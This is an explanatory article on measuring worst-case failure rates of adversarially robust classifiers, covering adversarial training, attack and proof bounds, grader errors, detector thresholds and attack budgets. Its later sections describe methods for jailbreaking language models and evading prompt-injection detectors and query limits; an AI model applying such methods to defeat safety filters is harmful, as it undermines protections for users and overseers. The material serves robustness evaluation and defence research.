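# Estimating Worst-Case Failure Rates of Adversarially Robust Classifiers

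## What a worst-case failure rate is

The worst-case failure rate of a classifier is the share of test inputs for which at least one permitted change makes the classifier fail. Benchmarks usually report the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the two rates can differ greatly.

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier might label a photograph "pig" or "airliner", and a text classifier might label a user's message to a language model "harmful" or "harmless". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights until it labels a large set of examples correctly. The developers then run the classifier on a test set of ordinary inputs that they kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy, and the share it mislabels is its clean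 error.

Clean accuracy is an average, so it can miss rare failures. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The noise looks random, but it was computed to cause this mistake. Mądry and Kolter compare such noise to a needle in a haystack, because a test on ordinary photographs will practically never include it.

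The altered pig is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the term for inputs made by applying a small, deliberately worst-case change to an example from the dataset. Calling a change small requires a way to measure it, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes both a radius and a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, in its definition. A common choice for images is the maximum norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than a limit called epsilon.

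### The formula

Let $f$ be the classifier and $(x, y)$ a test input with its correct label. Let $A(x)$ be the set of variants of $x$ that an attacker may submit, including $x$ itself. The failure indicator $\mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]$ equals 1 if the classifier mislabels the variant $x'$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{clean error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\,\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case failure rate} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]\Big]$$

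In the second line, the maximum for a test input is 1 if the classifier fails on any of the input's allowed variants and 0 if it gets them all right. The worst-case failure rate is the average of this maximum over the test inputs, so an input with one failing variant counts as much as an input with a billion. Because $A(x)$ contains the unaltered input, every clean mistake also counts, and the worst-case failure rate is never below the clean error.

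The expression comes from robust optimisation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it central to work on neural networks, and used the training loss, a smooth measure of how wrong an answer is, in place of the 0-or-1 indicator. Theorists call the quantity robust risk. It also applies to text if $A(x)$ contains, for example, every rewording of a harmful message that keeps the harmful meaning.

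The maximum is hard to compute because each image has too many allowed variants to try them all. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can change by up to 8 steps in either direction on the usual 255-step scale, there are roughly $17^{3072}$ variants, a number with about 3,780 digits.

For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, we can calculate exactly whether an input has a failing variant. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x + b$, and picks one of two labels by its sign. If we code the labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the answer is right when the score $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ lowers the score most by moving every pixel the full distance, in a direction set by the label and the sign of that pixel's weight. This reduces the score by $\epsilon$ times the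 sum of the absolute weights, $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. An input therefore has a failing variant exactly when its original score is at most $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean error was 1.6%. With epsilon at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, its error was 99%. The attack is exact for this model, so 99% is the worst-case failure rate itself rather than an estimate. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. The sum also helps explain why the effect is so large. With $n$ pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by at most $\epsilon$.

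### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs found by attacking it. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, runs an attack against the classifier as it currently stands, and adjusts the weights so that the attacked versions get the correct labels. Then it attacks again, because the new weights have new weak points. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues this is a problem with two layers,

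$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, the outer minimum the trainer's.

Adversarial training reduced the share of attacked digits that Goodfellow and colleagues' network mislabelled from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks still mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the type of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a network can train on many of them without encountering a change in the direction that makes it fail.

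But the 17.9% came from the same quick, one-step attack that had supplied the training examples, and the failure rate can be much higher under a stronger attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained a network against a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. It labelled 87.2% of clean images correctly, but only 0.01% under an attack that takes many steps. They also trained a network of the same design against the many-step attack. It was less accurate on clean images, at 82.0%, but labelled 45.8% correctly under that attack. Its worst-case failure rate is still at least 54%.

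### Existence, probability and effort

People often use "failure rate" to mean any of three different things: whether a failing variant exists, how likely one is to turn up by chance, or how much work it takes to find one.

The worst-case failure rate concerns existence only. The failure probability replaces the attacker with a stated distribution $q$ from which variants come at random:

$$\text{failure probability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]\,\big]$$

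*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, 2018) proposed measuring neural networks this way. It objected that when formal verification finds that a failure exists, it reports only that the network is not verifiable, without showing how bad the problem is. For a single input, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that the probability is zero if the distribution can't produce a failing variant, and otherwise it is the chance of drawing one. As long as $q$ produces only allowed variants, the failure probability is at most the worst-case failure rate, because an average can't exceed a maximum, but it can be smaller by any factor.

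Suppose each of 1,000 images has a million allowed variants, and exactly one variant of each image fails. The worst-case failure rate is 100%, but the failure probability is one in a million if every variant is equally likely. Someone who tries variants of one image at random will need about a million attempts on average to find a failure, while someone who can read the network's weights and follow the slope of its loss might need twenty.

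Real measurements show a milder version of this. The one-step network of Zhang and colleagues had 0.01% accuracy under attack but scored 88.9% under mild random noise. (The noise score is higher than the network's clean accuracy, so it presumably leaves out images the network got wrong without noise.) Part of the difference may arise because the noise and the attack cover different sets of changes. Still, the two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders. On the same network design, the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose scored 95.5% under noise and 32.5% under attack, while an older method called MART scored 94.3% and 51.3%.

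Improving a classifier's resistance to attacks seems to help its resistance to random changes more than the reverse. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on seven datasets. Adversarial training mostly improved both kinds of resistance but somewhat reduced clean accuracy, whereas methods aimed at the probability of failure under random changes kept more clean accuracy but left models less resistant to attacks. It also argues that this probability is the more practical measure, since many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. That argument is persuasive when inputs arise by chance, but weak when someone chooses them to cause a failure.

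The effort needed to find a failure is a separate quantity, because it depends on who is searching and how. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied simulated agents rather than classifiers, but their results illustrate the distinction well. In the median case, a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes from random starting positions. They trained a second network to predict falls, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid. When this network chose the starting positions, the search needed 33 episodes to produce a fall, about 3,000 times fewer, although the humanoid's failure probability had not changed.

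### Why rare failures matter

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, is about settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. In the paper's task, adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but the misses on ordinary test data stayed at two or three in 2,447, so a test set alone would not have revealed the change. The paper lists several ways that a failure not found in testing can appear in use.

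Checks during training can miss failures that later occur in deployment, partly because deployment produces far more outputs. People may be able to check some tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that follow. If the failure probability is one in a million, a check of 30,000 random outputs will find no failures about 97% of the time, but 300 million outputs will contain about 300.

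A failure probability applies only to a particular distribution of inputs, and that distribution can change. If a road sign classifier fails mainly in fog, it will fail rarely on a test set photographed in summer and often in a foggy November, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

An input's probability in ordinary traffic hardly matters to an attacker. An attacker who finds one input that gets through can send it again or share it, making the failure as common as they like. Attackers are limited by whether a failing variant exists and how hard it is to find. This is the main reason to estimate the worst-case failure rate for a filter that people have a motive to defeat, even if it performs very well on ordinary traffic.

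### Lower and upper bounds

Clean error is straightforward to estimate because it is an average, and a random sample bounds an average from both sides. It doesn't do the same for a maximum over an enormous set. If an attack finds a failing variant of an input, the classifier is not robust on that input, but if the attack finds none, either none exists or the attack was too weak. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes true robustness from the failure of a particular attack, and notes that an adversarial example may still be found after an attack fails.

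In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot explain that testing gives a lower bound on the failure rate, while a security guarantee needs an upper bound. A tester who has found $n$ failing inputs knows that at least $n$ exist, but a guarantee requires knowing that at most $n$ do. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Their example is a model that withstands the one-step attack but fails against one that needs more computation, as the CIFAR-10 network with 0.01% accuracy did.

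Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that still get the correct label after a named attack, and one minus it is a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. Usage varies, however. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reserves the term for the exact share of inputs that no allowed change can break, and notes that this share is generally intractable to compute and that attacks give only an upper bound on it. A stronger attack gives a lower, more informative upper bound.

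An upper bound on the worst-case failure rate requires proofs. For some inputs, it is possible to prove from the network's weights that the network labels every allowed variant correctly. The share of test inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and one minus the certified accuracy is the upper bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports both lower and upper bounds for the same networks, and they differ only because the solver ran out of time on some inputs. This exact method works on small networks. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and proofs as approaching the same value from opposite sides, but notes that exact methods don't scale to large networks. The gap between the two bounds can therefore stay wide for large networks.

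An upper bound from a proof also applies only to inputs in the set $A(x)$. For example, a proof about changes of up to epsilon per pixel does not cover a rotated image. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that the neighbourhoods researchers use are somewhat arbitrary and rather small, and that nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs around which a classifier should work correctly.

### A worked example

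Suppose a team tests a classifier on 1,000 images. The classifier labels 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The team attacks those 940 images and makes the classifier fail on 230 of them. Separately, a proof method shows that the classifier correctly labels every allowed variant of 600 images. Each of the 1,000 images then falls into one of four groups.

| Result for the image | Images | Failing variant? |
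|---|---|---|
| Wrong label before any attack | 60 | Yes |
| Correct at first, wrong after the attack | 230 | Yes |
| Correct after the attack, no proof | 110 | Unknown |
| Proof covers every allowed variant | 600 | No |

Robust accuracy after this attack is 71% (710 of 1,000 images), and certified accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy under the strongest attack that the rules allow must therefore lie between 60% and 71%, and the worst-case failure rate between 29% and 40%. The 110 images in the third row account for the whole gap. From the attack alone, the team could have concluded only that the worst-case failure rate was at least 29%, and from the proofs and the clean test alone, only that it was between 6% and 40%.

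The attack success rate is a different number, 230 out of 940 or about 24%, because it leaves out the 60 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If any image is among both the 230 and the 600, there is a mistake in the attack code, in the proof, or in the limit that the attack or the proof used.

More work on the third row narrows the range. If a better attack breaks 40 of the 110 images, the worst-case failure rate is at least 33%. If a better proof method then covers 50 of the remaining 70, the rate is at most 35%. Neither step reduces the sampling uncertainty from having only 1,000 images. If they are a random sample from a larger population, each end of the original range has a margin of error of about three percentage points at 95% confidence, so the range for the population is roughly 26% to 43%. More images would shrink those margins but leave the gap between the attack's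 lower bound and the proof's upper bound about as wide.

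## Defining the failure, the allowed inputs and the decision threshold

The range of 29% to 40% in the example above holds only for one definition of a wrong label and one set of allowed changes. Testers must fix both before running any attack, along with the attacker's knowledge and budget. If the classifier is a detector, which scores each input and flags those above a threshold, they must also fix the threshold. Changing any of these choices can move the result for the same classifier by tens of percentage points.

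### What counts as a failure

Comparing an image classifier's label with the original image's label can misidentify failures, because an attack may change what the image shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked for this on CIFAR-10. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, their best classifier mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 test images, for a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those images. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, and in 39% of those most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier.

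Leaving out the invalid images raises robust accuracy to 79.49%. This correction is rough because the human raters all belonged to the team, and no one rechecked the 7,371 images counted as correctly classified. Some of those images may also no longer fit their labels.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) made human agreement part of the definition of failure. It proposed a contest in which classifiers tell birds from bicycles. An attacker wins with any image that every human judge finds obviously a bird and the classifier calls a bicycle, or the reverse. The classifier may abstain without failing, but it must label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly so that it can't abstain on everything. Defenders can appeal the judges' verdict. A unanimity rule could exclude around half of the attack images made from scratch with image generators, including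 some real failures. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), all five annotators agreed on a label for more than 40% to 50% of such images, depending on the dataset.

Borderline cases are more common in text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) graded language models' answers to harmful requests from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance. It counted level 3 and above as failures, where level 3 was partial compliance, with caveats or missing steps. Counting only levels 4 and 5 would give a lower failure rate from the same answers. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply and ignored whether its instructions would work. That is reasonable for a test of refusals, but the resulting failure rate overstates how much usable help an attacker gets.

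Labellers disagree too. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Disagreement of this size limits how precisely anyone can measure an automatic grader's accuracy, because the grader is checked against human labels.

### Errors of automatic graders

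People can't read every output of an attack that makes thousands of attempts, so testers usually have another language model grade them. Suppose the grader wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of harmless answers and misses a share $\beta$ of harmful ones. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on attacks that run over many turns of conversation, relates the observed attack success rate to the true one:

$$\text{observed} = (1-\beta)\cdot\text{true} + \alpha\,(1-\text{true})$$

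The first term counts the real successes that the grader notices, and the second counts harmless answers that it mistakes for successes. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

In a check against human labels, the grader in *ATTCK-R* wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless answers and missed 18 of 122 violations, so $\alpha$ is about 9.6% and $\beta$ about 14.8%. With those error rates, an observed success rate of 10% implies a true rate of 0.6%, while an observed 70% implies about 80%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is 39%. Below that, the observed rate is higher than the true rate, which is a serious problem for tests of strong defences, where real successes are rare.

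*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its grader, both as shares of all 270 answers, and concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds. The formula uses the false positive rate among harmless answers and the false negative rate among harmful ones, which are both about 13%. When these two rates are equal, the grader understates attack success only if the true success rate is above 50%. This was true in the paper's sample, where people found violations in over 70% of answers, but it would not be true for a model on which attacks rarely succeed.

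The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good reason to doubt this. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful during attacks on four models, and people agreed on only 1,437 of them (22%). (The paper pairs its percentages with the wrong counts, but it also says that harmful labels were the least common, which fits 22%.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, other graders were right only a little more than half the time. The selection explains part of this, because one grader had already flagged every answer, which removed the easy refusals. Since people labelled only flagged answers, the study can't show how many harmful answers graders miss.

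False positives do the most damage when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one flagged answer to succeed. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 1,000 independent harmless answers will yield at least one false success 63% of the time, and 10,000 will almost certainly yield one. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each request, had the highest success rate in one of the paper's comparisons and the lowest after correction for false positives. A vote among several graders doesn't reliably fix this, because the graders were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. Collecting several flagged answers per request and having people read them helps more.

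### Limits on the size of a change

The maximum norm, also called L-infinity, is one of three common ways to measure the size of a change $\delta$ to an image:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

An L2 limit allows a larger change to a few values than an L-infinity limit does, and an L1 limit favours concentrated changes even more. Common limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 128/255 (about 0.5) in L2. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by 128/255 stays within the L2 limit but is 16 times the L-infinity limit. Neither limit's set of allowed images contains the other's, so a good result under one norm doesn't guarantee a good result under the other.

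Testers can therefore apply several limits at once and count an image as correct only if it survives the attacks under all of them. As *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, points out, this union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. One classifier in its comparison scored 41.0% under L-infinity, 25.5% under L2 and 52.9% under L1. These scores average 39.8%, but the union accuracy is 25.5%, which is the classifier's accuracy when an attacker can choose the type of change. The best union accuracy at these limits was 37.5%. With smaller L-infinity and L2 limits and the same L1 limit, the first classifier's training method did worst under L1, so the weakest norm depends partly on the limits testers choose.

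Allowing more kinds of change to the input lowers accuracy further. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Under the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Small changes or unrestricted inputs

Limiting attackers to small changes has several advantages. If a change is small enough, the original label still applies, so a computer can check millions of attacked images without anyone relabelling them. The limit is an exact number, so laboratories can compare results. Resisting small changes is also necessary for robustness, because an attacker with more freedom can still make them. The worst-case failure rate over a larger set of inputs is therefore at least as high as the rate over a smaller set inside it. This argument holds only if the small changes preserve the label, and the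 invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues, about 7% of the test set, show that 8/255 is not always small enough.

The best-known objection to these limits is that real attackers seldom face them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a message from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition anything. The popular example of a subtly altered stop sign is doubtful, since it is easier to knock the sign over. Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change under any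 norm.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its L-infinity limit. When they let an attack change the background pixels by any amount while leaving the digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also caused errors, after a median of six tries and without access to the classifier's weights.

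They add that an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until one fails, and that defences which lower clean accuracy make this easier. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissented. He argued that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them, and that the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

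Small-change limits remain the best tool for comparing training methods. For a filter that people want to defeat, the objection of Gilmer and colleagues seems decisive against relying on a low failure rate within a small limit, which is weak evidence about an attacker who can send anything. A high failure rate within that limit is still a sign that the filter is weak.

### Why language models are harder to specify

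*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why language models have no good equivalent of a perturbation limit. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. A language model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the input, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to. But allowing every input that leads to harmful output is too broad, because it would include asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker has already written.

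Success is harder to judge as well, since "harmful" has no formal definition. Many automatic graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and an attack that fools the model may fool the grader too. If a defence filters its outputs with the same model that grades them, it will look perfect, because it blocks exactly the answers that the grader would have counted as successes. Companies also update closed models without notice, so later testers may be unable to repeat a result.

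Some researchers argue the opposite, that preventing one kind of output everywhere is simpler than labelling every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that people can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A classifier that screens requests avoids some of these difficulties because it outputs a single score, but people must still decide which requests are harmful and whether a reworded request keeps its harmful purpose.

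### The decision threshold

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ and flags the input if the score is above a threshold $t$. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. For a harmful input $x$, the worst case is a failure when

$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} s(x') \le t,$$

that is, when some allowed variant scores no higher than the threshold. A detector with a low enough threshold flags everything and never fails in this sense, so a failure rate means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. Testers should first decide how many false alarms are acceptable, which depends on their cost. A spam filter that blocks an important email, for example, does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through.

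In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material a language model will process, such as a web page. Their own detector caught 94.80% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%, 65.33% at 0.1% and 47.53% at 0.05%. If it screened a million requests a day, of which 1,000 contained injections, then at the 1% rate it would catch about 948 injections and wrongly flag about 9,990 harmless requests. At the 0.05% rate it would catch about 475 and wrongly flag about 500.

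| False positive rate | False negative rate | Injections missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | 52 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 34.7% | 347 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 52.5% | 525 | 500 | 49% |

Every row uses the same detector, but it misses ten times as many injections in the last row as in the first. The injections came from a static attack set, so these false negative rates are lower bounds on the worst case.

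Comparisons between detectors can mislead when their false positive rates differ. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector called InjecGuard caught 20.4% of the injections and a rival, PromptGuard, caught 12.8%. PromptGuard caught 22.8% at its default threshold, but its false positive rate there was 2.9%. Which detector is better also depends on the rate chosen. PromptGuard did better at 0.1%, catching 9.4% to InjecGuard's 6.6%, and InjecGuard did better again at 0.05%. A common summary score, the area under the curve, doesn't show which detector is better at a given rate. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, which in effect averages over all thresholds. PromptGuard scores 0.874 and InjecGuard 0.765, even though InjecGuard is better at two of these three rates.

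Testers should set the threshold on harmless inputs kept separate from the test set, and not change it afterwards. Jacob and colleagues set theirs on the test data and wrote that they should have used validation data. Changing the threshold after an attack is worse, because a tester could lower it just enough to catch the attacks already found and still quote the old false positive rate. Low rates also take a lot of data to measure. Ten false alarms among 10,000 harmless inputs give an estimated rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%, and at the lower end of that range the PromptShield detector misses more than half of the injections.

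## Choosing how strong the attack must be

Once testers have defined the failure, the allowed inputs and the threshold, they must decide how strong an attacker to imitate. They choose what the attacker knows and sees, and set limits on its steps, restarts, queries, time or money. If the attacker has too little information or too few resources, a classifier that fails on almost every input can look robust.

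### What the attacker knows and sees

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) uses three levels of access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to raise the loss fastest. A scores-only attacker can submit inputs and see the model's score for each label. A label-only attacker sees only the final label.

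Attackers without gradients can estimate them from scores. In SPSA, the attacker nudges every pixel up or down at random, submits the image once with that pattern added and once with it subtracted, and compares the scores. Because a single comparison reveals little, the attacker averages thousands to approximate the gradient. An attacker who sees only labels can't do this, because a tiny nudge almost never changes the label. Such an attacker can instead start from an image that already gets a wrong label and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that this often gets as close to the original as the best white-box attacks do, but takes many more queries.

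Attackers can also train their own similar model, attack it with full access, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the real target. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls this the grey-box setting. This kind of attack needs few queries to the target, but its success depends on how similar the two models are.

White-box access is the natural default for a worst-case estimate, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. However, a particular white-box attack can be weaker than a black-box one. The attack in *Square Attack* (2019) uses only the model's output scores, yet it outperformed a standard white-box attack on several models. A white-box test should therefore include some attacks that don't use gradients, and count an input as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

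Security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, though some developers would rather not. The researchers are following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues say that this secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that attackers must not be able to work it out from queries. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions, but a single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can subtract the expected output and recover the vector. A large model's weights also seem a poor secret, since replacing them means training a new model.

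### How weak attacks mislead

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the true adversarial risk minus the risk measured using the attack. When risk is the failure rate, obscurity is the share of inputs for which a failing variant exists but the attack finds none.

They retested five published defences, first with attacks like those in the original papers and then with stronger ones. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2 on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

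| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% |
| Cleaning the image with a denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% |

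The denoising network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, but none of the attackers knew which defence they faced. Its developers' "white-box" test used images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier as one network, following the gradient through both, and reduced accuracy to zero. They also tested a detector that flags images to which a generative model assigns low probability. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of ordinary attack images but none of those that the attack had also optimised for high probability.

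Adversarial training was the only one of the five defenses that withstood SPSA. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under the gradient attack, so SPSA was the weaker attack here. It found failures that the gradient attack had missed on only 0.2% of images. This is encouraging, although Uesato and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive.

### Ample computation or a realistic budget

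Researchers disagree about how much computation the simulated attacker should have. Nasr and colleagues assume a large amount at every level of access, because they want to learn whether a defence works at all, not just whether it stops an attacker with little computation. They accept that a defence can work by making attacks require too much computation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption takes more computation than current technology can deliver, while people can buy 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors. With ample computation and attacks fitted to each defence, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

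Carlini and colleagues take the same view of image classifiers. They think few plausible attackers could compute 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. Assuming a strong attacker also makes sense when a test has no particular attacker in mind. For a self-driving car's vision system, a thorough search for failures substitutes for testing conditions that nobody foresaw.

The opposing view is that attackers have limited money and patience, and that deployment decisions depend on those limits. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow from computer security the idea of a work factor, which is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system. They imagine two language models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but a test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate. If attackers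 look for a return on their investment, defenders could protect a system either by making attacks fail or by making them too expensive to be worthwhile.

Their experiments measure how many arithmetic operations each attack uses, including those of any helper model and of the grader. On Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, an attack that uses gradients needed 20 trillion operations per request to reach 50% success against the smallest version and 400 trillion against one about 15 times larger. An attack that disguises the request in stock ways needed only 8 trillion and 23 trillion. Greater size therefore protected the model mainly against the gradient attack, which an attacker trying to save compute would avoid anyway. The compute budget can also change which model is more robust. When a second language model kept rewriting the requests, Qwen3-4B resisted better than its safety-trained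 version at low budgets and worse at high ones.

Services can limit attempts as well. *You Only Query Once* (2021) points out that a defender may lock out users who submit many slight variations of one image, and that heavy use of a paid service costs money and attracts attention. But attackers can get around such limits. The same paper presents attacks that spread their queries over many different images to find one change that works on most of them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that people who copy a model by training on its answers can pay for a higher tier or use several accounts. Attackers can also work on a substitute model, which uses none of the target's queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then succeeded on 15% of requests to the larger Qwen3-8B. A query limit would hardly have affected this approach,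 though more computation on the substitute didn't raise its success rate much.

Testing with an ample attack budget shows whether the defence works, while testing with a realistic one shows whether a particular attacker has the resources to break it. The second question is harder because the cost of a known attack is only an upper limit on the cost of breaking in, and someone may find a less costly attack. Evaluators can reasonably assume that some attackers have a small budget, but not that they will fail to find better attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues used three existing attacks, with at most ten queries per request and none fitted to a defence, so their cost figures could fall substantially.

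It makes sense to run the test with ample computation first. If it finds few failures, an attacker with less computation probably won't find many either. If it finds many, the next step is to measure how many an attacker could still find under the service's actual limits, and to report those limits with the result.

### Raising the budget until the curve flattens

A budget curve provides both answers. *Fair ASR* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, gives every attack the same number of calls to the target and plots the success rate at each budget up to that number. If $t_i$ is the call on which the attack first succeeds against input $i$ (infinite if it never does), the success rate at budget $B$ over $n$ inputs is

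$$\text{ASR}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,t_i \le B\,].$$

One run at the largest budget gives the whole curve if the tester records each $t_i$. However, Uesato and colleagues found that averaging more comparisons per step made SPSA slower to find its first failures, but more reliable at finding failures in the end. An attack tuned for a large budget can therefore understate what an attacker with a small budget could do, so the attack needs separate tuning for small budgets.

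To find where the failure curve levels off, testers can start with an attack budget that takes minutes to run, multiply it by ten each time, and plot the failures. They should choose a stopping threshold in advance, for example fewer than 5 new failures per 1,000 inputs. When a tenfold increase falls below that threshold, they switch to an attack that works differently, run it on the inputs the first attack did not break, and raise its budget in the same way.

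Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps until it levels off, then doubling the steps as a check. For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and some white-box attacks have needed a million steps. An attack needs more steps when each step is smaller or the perturbation limit is larger. Carlini and colleagues also advise starting the search from at least ten random points and reporting every setting, since a poor choice can change the success rate by an order of magnitude.

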